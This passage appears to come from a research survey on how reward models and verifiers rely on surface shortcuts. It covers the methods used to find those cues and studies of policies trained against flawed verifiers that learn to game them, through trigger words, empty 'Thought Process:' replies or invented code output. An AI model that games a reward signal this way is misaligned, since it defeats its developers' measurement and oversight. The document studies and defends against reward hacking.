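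This could be a response to style, or it could be correct, since changing "46.6% of participants" to "approximately 46.6%" makes the claim weaker and easier to support. People who compared a sample of rewrites with the originals judged only 81.8% to have the same meaning. Even among rewrites that added one decorative word, 10% failed this check.

A judge's verdict can also change when the input stays the same. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo et al., 2026) tested detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. It paraphrased the reasoning, made other changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, and repeated the tests with different random seeds. More than 80% of the instability came from the seeds. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts after a rewrite but 10% when rerun on the original, the rewrite accounts for only about 2 percentage points. This matters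 most for judges that sample their answers, since a reward model normally gives the same text the same score.

### Rewriting twice

Language models also tend to make changes that nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, noticed that GPT-4o corrects typing errors when told to change something else. In one example, they asked it to rewrite a film review full of typos so that it no longer began with a vowel, and the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The corrected spelling almost certainly caused the rise, but a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

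The solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the feature that the first rewrite changed, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of the review began with a vowel again but kept the corrected spelling. It scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is zero.

To see why this works, let $W$ be the feature under study, with $W = 1$ if the text has it. Let $Z$ stand for everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for everything it may change by accident, such as spelling. Suppose the score is a sum of two parts, $A(W, Z) + B(\xi)$. Comparing the original, which has the feature, with the first rewrite gives

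$$\big[A(1,Z) - A(0,Z)\big] + \big[B(\xi_{\text{original}}) - B(\xi_{\text{first}})\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect the tester wants to know, and the second is the error. Comparing the second rewrite with the first gives

$$\big[A(1,Z) - A(0,Z)\big] + \big[B(\xi_{\text{second}}) - B(\xi_{\text{first}})\big].$$

If rewriting has the same accidental effects in both directions, the last bracket averages to zero over many texts, but it may be nonzero for a single text. The method therefore estimates a cue's average effect and can't establish whether the cue changed a particular verdict.

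Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter shouldn't affect the score, so the correct estimate is close to zero. As they added more typos, the raw difference between the two groups and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

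In several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with double rewriting than with a raw comparison of longer and shorter replies. Some of the reported length bias may therefore come from other differences between long and short replies, such as how much information they contain.

One of the method's two assumptions is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Correcting spelling probably satisfies this, but adding detail may not. A language model often adds facts to lengthen a reply and removes them to shorten it. The two versions then differ in information as well as length, and a second rewrite doesn't cancel the difference.

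Bharadwaj and colleagues made their matched pairs this way, comparing a rewrite with more of a cue to a second rewrite with less. But the longer reply in their example also contains extra details. A second rewrite can't correct for this if the language model adds details only when it lengthens a reply.

The other assumption is that the two parts of the score add up. If a reward model penalised jargon only in badly spelled replies, the test would find no effect of jargon, because GPT-4o would correct the spelling in both rewrites. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient for the method to work, but don't claim that they hold for every reward model.

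### Edits that preserve the verdict by construction

Testers can avoid most of these problems by choosing an edit that can't affect the intended property. Swapping the box and the heading doesn't change a solution's reasoning or answer. Consistently renaming a variable doesn't change what a program computes, and a line of text in the prompt doesn't alter the image beside it. A short script can make such edits without also correcting the spelling, as a language model might.

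An edit can be guaranteed to preserve one property of an input and still change another. For example, replacing clear variable names with random letters leaves a program correct but makes it harder to read. A judge of correctness should ignore the change, so the edit can test it for a shortcut. A judge of overall code quality, however, may have a good reason to lower the score.

Sensitivity tests can use the same approach. A tester can replace a correct number with a wrong one of the same length, or use a formal prover to confirm that an altered step no longer follows, as Chi and Wang did for chains of logic. Altering a number works for almost any calculation, but a prover works only on reasoning that can be expressed in formal logic.

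Few edits of this kind exist for tone, jargon or vagueness, because changing them means choosing different words, which may slightly change the meaning. Testers still need people or language models to write the new versions for these cues, and readers to check that each pair differs only in the intended way.

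## How can an unknown shortcut be found and shown to be in use?

Tests that start from a suspected cue will miss cues nobody suspected. Even OpenAI's goblin audit compared outputs with and without words the company already had in mind. One of the strongest open reward models often prefers replies with three spaces between the words, which a tester who edits length, format and tone won't discover. To find a cue like that, testers need a source of candidates other than their own suspicions and a way to check whether the model relies on each one.

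### Candidates written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK automates both the search for shortcuts and the test of whether a text classifier uses them. GPT-4o read 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI in small batches, without their labels, and proposed recurring surface patterns. For each pattern, it also wrote a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One rule, for instance, returns true if the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. Such a rule always gives the same answer for the same pair, takes very little compute to run on a whole dataset, and can later sort examples for retraining. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compared each rule with its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. Removing duplicates and rules that still didn't work left 172 of the 625 candidates.

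They then measured how strongly each pattern went along with each label, using the odds ratio. If a cue occurs in 80 of 100 preferred replies and 20 of 100 rejected ones, for example, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{80/20}{20/80} = \frac{4}{0.25} = 16.$$

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 8 to 32. If the cue occurred in 8 of 10 preferred replies and 2 of 10 rejected ones, the ratio would still be 16, but the interval would run from 1.8 to 143.

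A rare cue can have a high odds ratio. A cue in 14 of 100 preferred replies and 1 of 100 rejected ones also has a ratio of about 16. Choosing replies by the common cue gives 80% accuracy, while choosing by the rare one gives 56.5%.

Testing 172 rules against three labels requires 516 comparisons, and about 26 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava corrected for this, and kept a rule only if the association appeared again in the 30% of examples they had held back, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. They ranked the remaining rules by odds ratio, coverage (the share of a label's examples that match the rule) and precision (the share of matching examples that have the label), and selected ten.

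### Removing the pattern

To test whether the classifier relied on a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava used the method described earlier, with GPT-4o editing the pattern out. They ran the rule again to confirm that the pattern was gone. To check that the correct label had not changed, they had Qwen3-32B label the edited pair without being told the original label. They counted a pattern as in use if the classifier's probability for the associated label fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant.

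Before making the edits, the researchers ran a simpler test. They took examples where a cue was present but its usual label was wrong, and checked whether the classifier chose that label unusually often. All ten cues passed this test for both classifiers, but only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa also passed the test based on edits. The simpler test can pass a cue that the classifier doesn't use, because examples that share a cue can also share other features, and one of those may cause the errors.

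The one cue that failed for both classifiers had the highest odds ratio, 10.0. It pairs a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. Removing this cue lowered the label's probability by an average of 7.4 points, more than for two of the cues that passed for BERT. But only 27 edited pairs were usable, and a test that small would miss an effect of that size about two times in three. It is safer to call the result undecided than to say that the classifiers ignore the cue.

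The edits are also imperfect. In one example, the premise describes temples in Nepal that take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis denies that any do. GPT-4o removed "neither" and "no one" from the hypothesis, and the edited pair no longer matched any of four rules. The measured effect therefore combines all four cues and may overstate the effect of each. The new sentence also contains "cannot", which isn't on the negation rule's word list. A classifier that relies on negation in general could still use that word, so the edit may understate reliance on negation. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits, from this task and one other, had kept the right label.

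That other task was detecting toxic comments, where people had labelled mentions of eight identity groups. Without using those labels, the search produced rules covering six of the eight groups, missing "male" and "female". Removing the rules' identity terms, along with any other patterns in the same comment, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. Ranking single words by their association with the "toxic" label produced only insults.

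On film reviews, the classifier used none of the 13 rules the researchers could test. The rules checked for words such as "terrible" and "superb", which help express a review's sentiment. Since the edits preserved the sentiment, the classifier could still infer it from the rest of the text. The result shows that the procedure doesn't confirm every strong correlation as a shortcut, but it is weak evidence about whether sentiment classifiers have other shortcuts.

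### Cues in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2. The rule with the highest odds ratio, 161, matches a refusal phrase in reply to a prompt about personal information. They describe this cue as an apologetic refusal. Apologetic words by themselves had a ratio of 25.5. The top rule had a precision of 1.00, so virtually every reply it matched was the preferred one. Its exact odds ratio means little, because with no exceptions the ratio would be infinite before any statistical correction.

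This result concerns only the dataset. Nobody removed the refusals and measured whether a reward model's score changed, so it isn't evidence that any reward model relies on them. The association is also partly legitimate, because refusing is often the right response to a request for private information. A phrase from the mathematics section is more suspicious. Replies with a stock sentence offering to help solve the problem "step by step" were preferred 86% of the time (odds ratio 22.7), and a similar opener fooled the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested.

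The same feature can have opposite effects in different datasets. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a few active features out of many. They applied it to the difference between two replies' text embeddings, then had a language model describe each feature. In votes from the LMArena website, a reply that refused the request won 31 percentage points less often than one that didn't, after controlling for length. Users also tended to vote for replies with headings, lists and bold text.

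This method used about four active features per pair to predict people's choices, and its improvement over guessing was 67% of a trained reward model's. The remaining 33% may include preferences that the features don't describe. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings probably don't represent correctness well.

A reward model can also have preferences that don't come from its preference data, and a search of that data alone would miss them. *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining* tested ten open reward models and found that their values differed according to the language model each was built from. Those built on Llama, for example, favoured words associated with agency.

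### Searching the scores of a reward model

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched directly for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. They had several language models answer prompts on 20 topics and scored the replies. Another language model used the replies and scores to propose features that were more common in the high-scoring ones. To test each proposal, they rewrote replies with and without the feature and compared the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the same rewrites, and a feature counted as a bias if the reward model favoured it and Claude did not. They then created new variations of the most promising candidates.

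The search produced 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics. Ten held up on new prompts when three different models did the rewriting. A typing error in one sampled reply led the search to the preference for triple spaces. The reward model penalised typing errors and repeated words, but its scores rose when the search moved on to extra spacing. A person listing likely cues would be unlikely to have tried extra spacing.

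Another candidate shortcut was an unsourced quotation from an official in replies to questions about events that never happened. This suggested a broader problem, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own test for invented details. Adding such details raised the score by an average of 2.5 points, although Claude preferred the version with them in only 16% of comparisons.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one reply above another. They checked each explanation with two edits, adding the named behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Both edits changed the score as predicted for only 38% to 48% of the trained model's explanations, and for 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. Some failures may come from poor edits, but a plausible explanation isn't enough to show that the reward model relies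 on the named behaviour.

He et al. identified six possible shortcuts from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. One is precise-sounding uncertainty, such as attaching a confidence of "roughly 80–90%" to an estimate without any basis. Fein et al. found that plain hedges lowered scores from other reward models, so the wording of a hedge may matter as much as its presence.

### Turning a reward model into a rubric

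OpenAI researchers tried to summarise a whole reward model in writing. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO, which trains a language model to write a rubric that reproduces the reward model's choices. The language model writes many candidate rubrics, and a fixed judge uses each one to compare pairs of replies. If the reward model gives the first reply a probability $p$ of being better and the judge gives it $q$, their disagreement is

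$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For $p = 0.9$, the disagreement is zero if the judge also gives 0.9, and 0.23 if the judge gives 0.6. Reinforcement learning then makes rubrics with low average disagreement more likely, and the next prompt includes notes on earlier attempts.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two chat reward models, one trained on the preferences of ordinary users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. For the ordinary users' model, the rubrics matched the reward model's choice in about 76% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Rubrics trained directly on the users' choices reached about 64%. The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths out some of the noise in individual choices.

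The rubric for the ordinary users' model rewarded concrete output such as code or lists "even if minor inaccuracies", and confirming the user's premise in a confident tone. The rubric for the experts' model penalised invented details and long menus of options. A third reward model, trained on people's judgements of web page design, gave visual layout more weight than whether the page worked, and in one example preferred a page with broken buttons.

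ARGO doesn't test whether changing a behaviour changes the score, so a criterion may be in the rubric only because it correlates with something else the reward model uses. Agreement of 76% also leaves about a quarter of the choices unexplained. A cue that decides one pair in a hundred can change the agreement rate by at most one percentage point, so training rewards the rubric writer little for mentioning it.

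### Reading the internal features

A reward model's internal activity might reveal cues that its scores don't. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for features linked to Markdown formatting in six reward models built on Llama. They made 500 pairs of replies with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and used sparse autoencoders to find features that were consistently more active for the Markdown version. Most were in layers 1 to 3. Switching off ten such features raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style, which is evidence that the models were using those features.

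This method can locate a shortcut that researchers already suspect, but it doesn't discover new ones. The autoencoders also came from the original Llama model and reproduced the reward models' activity poorly after layer 9. Sun and colleagues therefore searched only the first ten of 32 layers, so they would have missed any format features in later layers.

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Riggs and Brinkmann used sparse autoencoders to look for cues without naming them first. They doubted that their method could find spurious features unaided, because it had missed some of the features that affected the reward. Wang and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, with less success than they had searching the scores. Even a good decomposition needs interpreting, because it doesn't show which feature stands for which attribute of a reply, as *BiasReducer* (2026)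 points out.

There is also a difference between a component's contribution to the score and its causal effect. A typical reward model computes its score from the final internal representation $h$ as $r = w\cdot h + b$. Since $h$ is a sum of contributions $c_i$ from the model's components, the score splits exactly into

$$r = b + \sum_i w\cdot c_i.$$

The size of a component's term was a poor guide to its effect on the score in the two reward models that Nadaf (2026) tested in *reward-lens*. Nadaf swapped each component's activity between the better and the worse reply and measured how much the score changed. The rank correlation between the terms and these measured effects was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. A component with a small term can have a large effect through later components, and other components can make up for the loss of one with a large term. A cue that seems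 prominent inside a model therefore needs an intervention test, just like a cue found in the data.

Fein and colleagues report that simple linear changes to a reward model's internal activity can correct some biases but not others. A search for single directions inside a model may therefore miss some of its shortcuts.

### How much a clean result is worth

| Study | Where candidates come from | Test of reliance | Cues it can miss |
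|---|---|---|---|
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Training examples | Removing the pattern | Tone, topic and anything else a short rule can't define |
| Movva and colleagues | Preference data | None | Preferences from pretraining |
| Wang and colleagues | Sampled replies and their scores | Matched rewrites | Cues absent from the samples, or that Claude also likes |
| He and colleagues | Pairs of scored replies | Adding and removing the behaviour | Cues that don't differ within the pairs |
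| Sodhi and colleagues | The reward model's choices | None | Rare cues, and cues that matter only for some kinds of prompt |
| Sun and colleagues | A cue chosen in advance | Switching off internal features | Unsuspected cues, and features in later layers |

If a search finds nothing, its value depends on how often it finds a shortcut that is there. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the verifier has a serious shortcut, and let $r$ be the search's chance of finding it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

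$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

If the probability that a shortcut exists starts at 60%, a search that finds none lowers it to 31% when the search method detects 70% of shortcuts, but only to 55% when it detects 20%.

Testers can estimate $r$ by planting cues. Wang and colleagues did this by changing a reward model's scores whenever a reply opened with a word like "Sure", contained section headings or contained a list. The language model that proposes candidates often named the opening word even when random noise nearly hid the word's effect on the scores. The language model did worst when almost all or almost none of the sampled replies contained the planted cue.

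These planted cues are all well known, and the strong results under heavy noise suggest the language model may have been guessing from general knowledge about replies. The search might do worse on an odd cue such as triple spaces, which it reached only because one reply contained a typing error. Planting several strange cues, some of them rare, would give a more realistic estimate of $r$.

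## What happens when a model is trained against a verifier with a shortcut?

During training against a verifier, the policy generates the outputs that the verifier scores. Outputs with a certain cue may be rare at first, but training makes them more common if the cue raises their scores. The damage therefore depends on both how often the verifier makes mistakes and whether the policy can learn to produce the cue.

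### How training reinforces a wrong answer

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. An answer with reward $r_i$ has the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all answers in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

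Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question. Two are correct, and one of the six wrong answers contains a phrase that the verifier always accepts. These three get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.375}{0.484} = +1.29 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.375}{0.484} = -0.77.$$

Training reinforces the wrong answer that contains the phrase as strongly as the two correct ones. A perfect verifier would have given the correct answers an advantage of +1.73 and all the wrong ones −0.58, so the verifier's mistake also means that training reinforces the correct answers less. If the phrase later spreads to all eight answers, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0. The policy then learns nothing from the question, even if most of its answers are wrong.

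### Random errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random verifier errors from systematic ones. A *random error* is equally likely for every correct answer, or for every wrong one, regardless of the question or how the policy words its answer. A *systematic error* depends on the question or the answer, for example on whether the answer contains a keyword.

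Let $r^*$ be the reward that a perfect verifier would give, 1 or 0. If the actual verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, both at random, then its expected reward, as Gupta and Joshi write it, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.2$ and $\rho^- = 0.1$, a wrong answer earns 0.2 on average and a correct one 0.9. Subtracting the group's mean removes the shared 0.2, which leaves a difference of $1-\rho^+-\rho^- = 0.7$ between correct and wrong answers instead of 1. The policy still learns to prefer correct answers, but from a weaker signal. It would learn nothing if this difference were zero, and would learn to prefer wrong answers if it were negative. Because the errors are random, the policy can't learn to cause them by changing its wording.

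In one run in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flipping. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped, although correct answers should still have earned 0.4 more than wrong ones on average. Slower learning can also lower final accuracy if training stops after a fixed number of steps.

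### Planted word triggers

Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, so they could always compute the true reward. They deliberately added errors to the checker, then trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 500 new sums, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

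| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did fairly little harm, though rejecting half of the correct answers at random lowered OLMo's accuracy to about 80%. Systematically rejecting answers in a particular format did almost no harm, because the models learned to avoid that format. Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more harm.

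When the shortcut was the word "Certainly", accuracy rose above its starting level of about 20% and then levelled off. The policy learned to open with the word and then reason much as before, usually correctly. Once nearly all of its outputs contain the word, nearly all get the same reward, which provides little signal for further improvement. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar effect. When its verifier checked only the outcome and not the explanation, rewards reached their maximum within a few steps, leaving almost no training signal.

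Rewarding the word "python" also reinforced a way of answering that went with it. The policy wrote code that it had no way to run and made up the output, rather than just adding the word to its usual working. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

### Which triggers cause a collapse?

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with a measure they call *conditional advantage*. If $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that output $y_i$ would have under a perfect verifier, then

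$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

With a perfect verifier, correct answers in the group of eight have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. A phrase that occurs in one correct answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while one that occurs only in wrong answers has −0.58. A positive value means outputs with the phrase are better than average, so rewarding the phrase also rewards some good behaviour.

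The effect of a trigger also depends on how often the policy uses it before training. To study both factors, the researchers trained OLMo separately on dozens of three-word triggers, each of which occurred in 5% to 15% of its starting outputs. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
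| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. They come up naturally when the policy works through a sum, so it could use them and still answer correctly. The other two had nearly equal conditional advantages but led to opposite outcomes. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions without answering. With "let me verify", it stopped using the phrase and learned to do the sums.

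The difference in frequency may explain this. The policy wrote four answers to each question. If a phrase occurs independently in 12.8% of answers, about 42% of these groups of four contain it, compared with 22% for a phrase that occurs in 5.9%. In the other groups, training rewards only correct answers, and these two phrases tend not to appear in correct answers. A rare phrase can therefore disappear before the policy learns to exploit it. But this comparison rests on one run per phrase, and copying the instructions may be easier to learn than other bad habits.

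A trigger that doesn't always work is also less harmful. When the checker accepted "python" outputs only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word, and training was close to normal. At that rate, once the policy can solve more than half of the sums, it gets more reward from solving them than from writing "python".

#### The starting error rate is a poor guide

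Developers usually measure a verifier's error rate on a fixed set of outputs, but training changes the outputs. Few of the starting outputs contained "python", so the checker triggered by that word made few mistakes at first. A checker that rejected every answer in English at first rejected nearly all correct answers, but it only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that fooled the language detector.

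Egashira and colleagues also compared two checkers that accepted nearly correct answers. One accepted errors in either direction, and the other accepted errors on only one side of the true answer. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers, so its starting error rate was lower, but the policies trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. Training with it probably led them to guess consistently too high or too low.

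How much harm a verifier with a shortcut does also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger had no effect on it.

### Mistakes that many questions share

In theory, training need not make a policy exploit a verifier's mistakes more than it did at the start. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

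$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Ideal training multiplies the probabilities of two answers with the same reward by the same factor. If the starting model is four times as likely to give the correct answer as a wrong one that the verifier also accepts, the ideal trained policy will be too.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied why real training departs from this ideal in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, a setup small enough to compute the probability of every answer. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each problem, so its error rate was always the same. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

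Before training, 12.8% of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. Training cut this proportion to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but raised it to 16.0% on average when all 64 problems shared the same one. Accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. Across the ten runs with a shared wrong answer, the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56%, but at a higher learning rate it rose in all ten, by 60 percentage points on average.

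Training on one problem affects the others because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. Reinforcing "77" as an answer to one problem makes the network more likely to write "77" for others. Training lowers that probability again where the verifier rejects "77", but not if the verifier accepts it for every problem. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the effect.

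Li, Pandey and Chen then compared two repairs to a verifier that made both kinds of mistake. Each repair removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Fixing the mistake shared by all the problems led to accuracy 38 points higher than fixing the scattered ones at the higher learning rate, and 8 points higher at the lower rate. These figures come from a network with about 100,000 parameters, so they may not carry over to language models. But a surface cue such as a stock opening resembles the shared mistake, since a policy can use it in reply to almost any question.

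### Policies that found a shortcut by themselves

Zhao and colleagues began studying empty responses after a training run in which a shortcut emerged without anyone planting it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:", and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of the outputs.

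The policy may have dropped the rest of its answers because a real attempt gives a judge something to reject. If the judge accepts an empty response 90% of the time, attempting the problem earns more reward only if the judge accepts attempts more often than that. The run included a small KL penalty, but it didn't prevent the collapse.

Policies don't always find such a shortcut. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 10 runs with a judge on MATH problems differed only in their random seed, and 5 of them collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps. Another study planted eight biases in judges, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps. A short trial run without problems is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train on.

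The reward that favoured goblins in ChatGPT was a milder case, since it spread a verbal habit without any reported loss of correctness.

#### Training on process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, using only scores from a process reward model. They summarise the outcome as reward scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the trained model behaved differently with each of the two reward models they used.

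With Skywork's 1.5B model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy replied to every problem with a one-sentence statement that it would solve the problem step by step.

The Qwen result follows from using the lowest step score as the total, because adding steps could never raise that total. A model trained to find the first wrong step may be right to give a high score to a sentence that makes no mathematical claim, since the sentence contains no error. The fault is in rewarding only the absence of errors. The Skywork score was meant to estimate the chance of a correct answer, so its rise to 0.8 is a clearer failure of the reward model.

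To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve problems from AIME 2025, then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained one, and 0.472 for the trained one's solutions after rephrasing. The share they attribute to style is

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

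This estimate is rough because it doesn't account for how much rephrasing would have lowered the original policy's scores, so some of the 0.169 could be a general effect of rephrasing. That effect is probably small, since rephrasing lowered scores by only 0.02 on average in the earlier tests of a larger Skywork model. The other 57% could come from cues that survive rephrasing, such as the number of steps or the kind of mathematics mentioned, rather than from better reasoning.

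A model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve very few AIME problems, so accuracy in the Skywork run was near zero from the start and the policy had few correct answers to learn from. The run shows that the score can rise a long way without real progress, but it doesn't show that training destroyed an existing ability. Gupta and Joshi do cite a case of lost ability, in which accuracy on the much easier GSM8K problems fell from 71% to 31% after training against a process reward model.

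### Over-optimisation

Before these studies, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the gap between a reward model's score and true quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. Getting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated the preferences of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, or "gold" standard. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies.

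At first both scores rose. With further optimisation, the proxy score continued to rise but the gold score fell, an effect known as *over-optimisation*. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold score, one for picking the best of $n$ replies and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

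The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, and the whole gain is gone by $d = 5$. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and did not give a better gold score for the same distance from the starting model.

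Their analysis also shows why random error can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. For each extra point of proxy score, the expected gold score rises by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. More noise shrinks the gain but never makes it negative. The observed fall therefore requires a different kind of noise, or errors that depend on what the policy writes, such as a preference for a surface cue. The experiments don't identify which cues were involved, and the gold model may have had its own shortcuts.

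Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that performance grows roughly with the square root of $\min\{\log M, K\}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, letting the policy move further brings no benefit without more data, and the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with $K$.

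### What the training record can't reveal

A developer normally sees the verifier's reward during training, and not the true accuracy. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed when the two move in opposite directions. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, the share of correct outputs is $p(1-q)$. This falls while the reward rises whenever

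$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt} > 0.$$

For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 90% while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 30% to 70%, the share of all outputs that are both accepted and correct falls from 35% to 27%.

They showed an extreme case with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The shortcut was unusually easy to find because the researchers had first trained the model on examples that included copied hints.

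Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect such errors in general from the prompts, outputs, verdicts and gradients alone. Suppose every accepted output is correct in one case, and half of the accepted outputs are wrong in another. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, the training runs and their records are identical, so a monitor must give the same answer for both, however much data it has from that verifier.

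The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about what a correct output looks like, but people usually have some. Zhao and colleagues could tell something was wrong when the responses shrank to a few words, because they knew those words didn't answer the questions. The elaborate wrong solutions in the Skywork run are harder to recognise, so a developer would need to check a sample of answers with something other than the reward model.

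## Which training methods reduce reliance on shortcuts?

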